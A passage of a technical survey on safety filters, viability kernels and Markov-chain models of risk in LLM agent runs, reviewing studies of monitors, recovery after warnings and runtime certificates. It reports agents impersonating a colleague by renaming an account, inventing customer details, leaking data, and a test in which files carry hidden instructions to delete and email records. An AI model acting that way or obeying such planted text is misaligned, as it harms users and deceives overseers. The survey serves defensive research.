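The kernel becomes informative when stopping is unsafe, as it is for the moving car, or when silence is a failure. If an assistant has 200 tokens to give an urgent warning that takes 20, a text with 10 tokens left and no warning yet is outside the kernel, even if every word so far is harmless. Stopping partway can also cause harm, as when an instruction to touch a wire ends before the words "after switching off the power".

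A kernel can also be informative when stopping is impossible and only small corrections are available, as in the example with x. Karnik and Bansal limit the size of their corrections, so they could use a kernel to identify responses that no series of allowed corrections would keep safe. They would have to estimate the best result that such a series could achieve, whereas they compute V assuming no corrections.

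For an ordinary chatbot that may refuse at any time, a good classifier and a stop rule can therefore do most of what a kernel could do. Defenders of the control approach can reply that refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. If the definition of failure includes such refusals, some states are worse than they look, but someone then has to specify what counts as an adequate answer.

### Safety up to a probability and a horizon

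When tokens are sampled at random, a rollout can't be guaranteed to stay safe. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 tokens is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or 9.5%. To keep this below 1%, the risk per token must be below about one in ten million. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million tokens without a failure.

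A kernel that demands zero risk forever is therefore empty if every available policy leaves some risk at each step. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, replace it with a kernel that has a horizon T and a confidence level β. It contains the states from which some policy avoids failure up to time T with probability at least β. Let P(t, x) be the highest achievable probability of lasting from time t to T. It is 0 if x is a failure and 1 for any other x at time T. At earlier times,

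P(t, x) = max over actions of E[P(t + 1, x′)],

where x′ is the next state. Working backwards from T gives P everywhere, and the kernel consists of the states where P is at least β. One minus P is the committor probability for failure under the best available policy. If a model would fail from some state 60% of the time and the best corrections would reduce this to 2%, the gap between the two numbers is what a filter could contribute.

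Doyen and De Lara's example has three safe positions, −1, 0 and 1. At each step the controller must move the system exactly one place left or right, and a random push of one place follows with a probability of 1% in each direction. From −1 or 1, the controller moves the system to 0, and no push can take it out of the safe set. From 0, the controller has to move it to an edge, where a push in the same direction takes it out. Doyen and De Lara report that a system starting at 0 has a 67% chance of lasting 40 steps. Their calculation swaps two probabilities, as if the system usually stayed at 0, although the rule forces it to move. The correct figure is about 82%, because the system can fail only on about every second step. The kernel for 40 steps therefore contains all three positions at a confidence level of 80% and none at 90%.

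Pandya and colleagues' equation instead handles chance by averaging the values of the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a state with a value of 10 nine times in ten and −1 once in ten. The average is 8.9, so the filter approves the action if the margin is positive just after it, but one run in ten is then bound to fail. A filter that used Doyen and De Lara's probability could reject the action for any β above 90%.

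Other recent methods also allow some risk or cover only a finite horizon. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, by Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, guarantees only with a certain probability that its steering avoids unwanted meanings. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite-horizon kernel, and *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (2026) bounds the risk of irreversible harm from agents.

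### Computing a kernel in high dimensions

The classical way to compute a kernel is to divide the state space into a grid and calculate a value for every point. In the driving test, Pandya and colleagues' filter took an input of 370 × 1,024 numbers. Even with only two possible values for each number, the grid would have 2^378,880 points, far too many to calculate.

Defenders of these methods reply that a neural network can learn the kernel from examples, since a system visits only a tiny part of the space. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn one from recorded runs, using the kind of trimming that Heim and Spröwitz describe. They prove that the learned kernel lies within the true one if the system has no randomness, the recorded behaviour includes safe continuations often enough, and the networks' errors are small enough. Missing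 data matter because the method never restores a state it has wrongly removed, and it can then wrongly remove the states that lead to it. They tested the method on simulated robots and vehicles, not language models.

Sampling can avoid the size of the state space altogether. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask which measurable outputs a user can obtain from a model, such as replies of a given length or degree of formality. If the outputs fall into N categories, the number of samples needed to find every category with a probability of at least p, with a chance of error of at most δ, is the larger of N and

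ln(N / δ) / (−ln(1 − p)).

For two categories, toxic and non-toxic, with p = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 368 samples, however large the model is. For p = one in a million, it is about 3.7 million, so finding rare failures still takes many samples. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, and an attacker may use inputs from outside it. Cheng and colleagues found that control was fragile even on simple tasks and varied considerably between models.

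### Deciding what counts as failure

Every safe set depends on a definition of failure. A spending limit or a collision can be defined by a simple measurement, but the definition of deception or bad medical advice has to come from human judgements or a learned classifier. The same difficulty arises in robotics. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters for robots with cameras, in which the failure margin is also a classifier trained on labelled examples. If the classifier misses a kind of failure, the filter can steer the system towards it.

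Pandya and colleagues measure outcomes in the world, which requires a simulator that reproduces them reliably, and they acknowledge that many tasks have none. A safety margin, as in Singh and colleagues' work, protects against classifier errors up to a known size, but an attacker looks for the inputs where the error is largest. Tran and colleagues' separate barriers make it easier to add new kinds of harm, but someone must first think of each kind and collect examples of it.

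Filters can also take their definition of failure from an instruction. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter for robot arms that takes a constraint in plain language as input, such as not disturbing a particular object. It reduced violations and worked partly for constraints that were not in its training data. The approach still needs a way to detect when a constraint has been broken. Tabbara and colleagues propose using a model that processes images and text, which makes the definition flexible but makes its accuracy depend on another learned model.

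## Points of no return in agents' tasks

The state of an agent's run includes things outside the context window, such as files, accounts and payments. Some of these states are absorbing, meaning that the run cannot leave them. A chatbot can correct a bad sentence in its next reply, but once an agent has emailed a confidential file, the recipient has it whatever the agent writes afterwards.

A "trap" here can mean either that nobody can restore the earlier state of the world or that the model keeps acting badly although the damage is still repairable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with elements of both. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. It could not take back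 the message, but it was waiting only because of a mistaken belief, and it could have restored the account name and contacted the right person.

### A small absorbing chain

Suppose an agent's run is either safe or at risk. At each step, a safe run stays safe with probability 0.9, becomes at risk with probability 0.08 and finishes the task with probability 0.02. An at-risk run stays at risk with probability 0.6, returns to safe with probability 0.3 and commits a violation with probability 0.1. Finishing and violating are both absorbing states, which the run cannot leave.

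Let s be the chance that a safe run eventually ends in a violation, and r the chance for a run at risk. These are committor probabilities, and they satisfy

s = 0.9s + 0.08r

r = 0.6r + 0.3s + 0.1.

The equation for s gives s = 0.8r. Substituting this into the equation for r gives r = 0.625 and s = 0.5, so half of all runs that start safe end in a violation. The risk builds slowly, since the chance of a violation within five steps is 4.8% from the safe state and 25% from the at-risk state.

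Small changes to the chain show how much depends on recovery and on whether runs can finish:

| Change to the chain | Violates | Finishes | Stuck at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The agent never returns from at risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| A filter blocks every violation, and the agent returns as before | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A filter blocks every violation, and the agent never returns | 0% | 20% | 80% |
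| The task never finishes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the second and fourth rows, the agent stays at risk instead of returning. A filter prevents the harm in both cases where it acts, but the agent must also recover to do its job.

### Fitting a chain to real runs

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted an absorbing chain to 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. They described each step by the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful tool it had used, and how reversible its actions were. Twelve rules converted this description into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A run reached "violated" once the agent had read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

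Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and Claude Haiku labelled the rest. The labels depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote, so an email that left out all personal details could still count as a leak.

Dhodapkar and Pishori then counted 2,375 transitions between levels in 285 of the runs. Of the steps that started at mild, 74% stayed there, 13% rose to elevated and 13% went directly to violated. The level never fell, because reading a file can't be undone.

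The fitted chain has no state for finishing a task, so every run in it eventually ends in a violation, as in the last row of the table above. In the data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without one. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents normally finish and stop, and they limit their predictions to the next five steps. They call a level a point of no return if the chance of a violation within those steps exceeds 85%.

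| Task type | Runs with a violation | Chance within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Below 5% |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | Below 5% |

Only communication tasks had points of no return. But all 100 of those runs ended in a violation, so reaching the mild level showed only that the violation was near, and did not make it any more certain than it was at the start. An agent at that level could still avoid the violation, because it has not yet both read sensitive data and used the network. The 85% describes what this model tends to do if nobody stops it, whereas the violation itself cannot be reversed once it happens.

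### What the Markov assumption leaves out

A Markov chain treats all runs at the same level alike, regardless of how they got there. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all the tasks, the mild level looked more dangerous than the critical level: the chance of a violation within five steps was 46.3% from mild and 29.5% from critical. Communication and research tasks, which always ended in a violation, made up a disproportionate share of the mild states. Fitting a separate chain to each task type removed this reversal.

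Earlier levels still helped predict the next one. Predictions were correct 75.3% of the time using only the current level and 83.6% of the time using the last three. A statistical test also rejected the Markov assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. However, a monitor that used the last two levels caught no more violations than one that used only the current level.

A chain can give the right average chance of a violation and still mislead if tasks differ in hidden ways. In the small chain, suppose that half the tasks offer no way to commit a violation, while in the other half each step in the at-risk state leads to one with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. The chance of a violation from the safe state is then zero for the first half and 62% for the second. A single chain fitted to all the tasks would give 31% for every run. It also wouldn't account for the fact that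 a run with many harmless steps in the at-risk state probably comes from a task where no violation is possible.

### Predicting the task or the run

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor is given the task type, looks up the risk for the current level and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. On 72 new runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that evaluated each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs.

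The much simpler rule of flagging every communication and data-handling run at the first step would probably do as well as the monitor. The test runs had about the same mix of tasks and violations as the full collection, so this rule would catch about 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag about 4 safe runs. The monitor's results therefore don't show that it can distinguish a dangerous run from a safe run of the same task.

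*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found this problem across many monitors of ordinary task failure. The paper measured how often a monitor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one. Guessing gets 0.5 on this measure. Suppose an agent solves one task nine times in ten and another once in ten. A monitor that bases its risk scores only on the task gets 0.9 on the combined runs, but 0.5 on the runs of either task alone.

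Within a single task, most early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In one collection of coding runs, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, so some information appears later. A monitor needed a score of about 0.84 to 0.93 for stopping runs early to save a worthwhile amount of computing. A monitor for violations might not need to be as accurate, because a leak can do far more harm than a wasted run.

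### Recovery after a warning

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do after a warning, using customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each served as both the agent and its verifier, which could reject a proposed action and give a reason. The agent had up to three attempts per turn, and the program accepted the third even if the verifier rejected it.

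The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. Even so, no more than 5.3% of runs in any setting completed the task without breaking a rule. Many violations involved invented customer details. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 after a customer declined to give any details, and the simulated shop accepted it. Checking also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

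According to *The Verifier Tax*, the agent entered a loop or stalled until the turn limit in nearly 85% of interventions. The paper's other figures suggest that the models were bad at the tasks rather than trapped. Runs without any rejection or tool error succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with rejections but no tool errors. Runs with rejections may have involved different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a rejection. More than 95% of rejections were not followed directly by another, and only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached three in a row. A rejected action changes nothing in the shop's records, so the 85% figure reflects the model's behaviour rather than irreversible damage to those records.

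An experimenter can isolate the effect of help by continuing the same run with and without it, much like resampling an answer from a partial text. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-14B on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The researchers gave the agent outdated or incomplete information about its surroundings, then let one copy look again while the other carried on. Looking again rescued some runs but spoiled others that would have succeeded.

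They used these pairs to train a program that decides when another look is worth the risk. The program raised the success rate on 300 test runs from 70.3% to 73.3%, a gain of nine runs, and did not intervene in any run where the information was correct. The false information did not alter the simulated house, so this test also measures a model's ability to recover.

### Where errors enter long runs

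Agents often go wrong well before any trouble is visible. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven coding models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7, half were unrecoverable by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign of trouble by about step 16.

"Unrecoverable" here means only that the annotators saw no successful recovery after that step. Every failed run must have such a point, even if its files were easy to restore and another attempt would have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how long agents kept failing, not when the environment became impossible to repair. Resampling from step 12 would show how many of the runs could no longer succeed.

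A November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents or the surrounding software responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

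This result depends partly on the sample, which leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent corrected its mistake. Claude made the annotations, and nobody has yet compared them with a full human annotation, though in 59% of the runs that allowed a comparison, Claude placed the error within one step of the point people had marked as decisive.

In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study measures mistakes that persist in the agents' plans and beliefs. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agents would have followed it again. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents to check.

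### Actions that may already have happened

If a payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost, an agent may see an error, try again and charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults of this kind into 12 simulated business tasks. It ran each task with and without the fault and counted recovery only when the agent succeeded without the fault.

Two small Llama models recovered in 46.7% of these cases, averaged over three recovery methods. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 21.5% when the software simply repeated a failed call. With the same method, they recovered in 78.4% of cases where the connection failed before anything had changed. When the servers recognised repeated requests and ignored them, recovery from lost confirmations rose to 97.2%, with no duplicates.

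*UndoBench* measures damage to the world, and the same retry can be harmless or harmful depending on what has already happened. Some of this damage can be reversed. For example, a company can refund a duplicate charge.

Faults that interrupted a change halfway were harder to recover from. Simple retries recovered none of the four tasks that allowed this test, and checking the outside system first worked on only one. In another task, the interruption left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the recovery method had no step for removing it. Detecting a fault doesn't help if no available action repairs it, which is the situation outside a viability kernel.

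### Certificates for any agent behind a filter

If nobody can undo an action, a filter has to stop it beforehand. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (October 2026), Baheri and Wei calculate how much risk remains with such a filter in place. They describe the world with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether someone has confirmed the change. They use records of past runs to determine how these facts change after each action.

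Let V_k(s) be an upper bound on the chance of irreversible harm within k steps from state s. It is 1 if the harm has already happened, and V_0(s) is 0 otherwise. For a run that is still in progress,

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions of [ max over plausible q of Σ q(s′) × V_(k−1)(s′) ].

Here q gives the probabilities of the possible next states s′, and q is plausible if it is close enough to the recorded frequencies. Suppose there are 20 combinations of state and action, each with two possible outcomes and 1,000 records. For 95% confidence, the method must allow for the worse outcome's probability being up to 5.8 percentage points above its recorded frequency. With 100,000 records each, this margin shrinks to 0.6 points. If an action has too few records, the method assumes the worst outcome listed for that action.

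The program forbids actions one at a time until the bound at the start is low enough. The formula assumes the most dangerous permitted action at every step, so the bound holds for any agent whose actions pass through the filter. The bound depends only on how the world responds to actions, whereas Dhodapkar and Pishori's probabilities also reflect one model's habits and could change with the next model.

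The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The chosen facts and the next action determine the probabilities of what follows, which is the Markov assumption again.
- Harm is permanent once it has happened.
- The agent can always stop, and stopping is safe.
- The world responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.
- The engineers have listed every possible outcome of each action.

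On a small grid with known probabilities, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. The bound also held for all 100 sets of records at each of two sizes. In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei tested a scripted agent and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, each at two temperatures. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete records and email them out. Without the filter, up to 84.7% of an agent's runs caused harm, while none of the 1,050 runs with the filter did.

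They also tested whether earlier states affected what happened next. The full set of facts passed, but when they removed the fact about confirmation, four of the seven testable cases failed. The test can reveal a missing fact but can't prove that the set is complete.

The filter prevented irreversible harm with both the 1.5-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models, and it sometimes helped the larger one recover. At temperature zero, the larger model completed 3.3% of its tasks without the filter and 38.7% with it, because after a rejection it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smaller model started every run with the same forbidden command and never completed a task.
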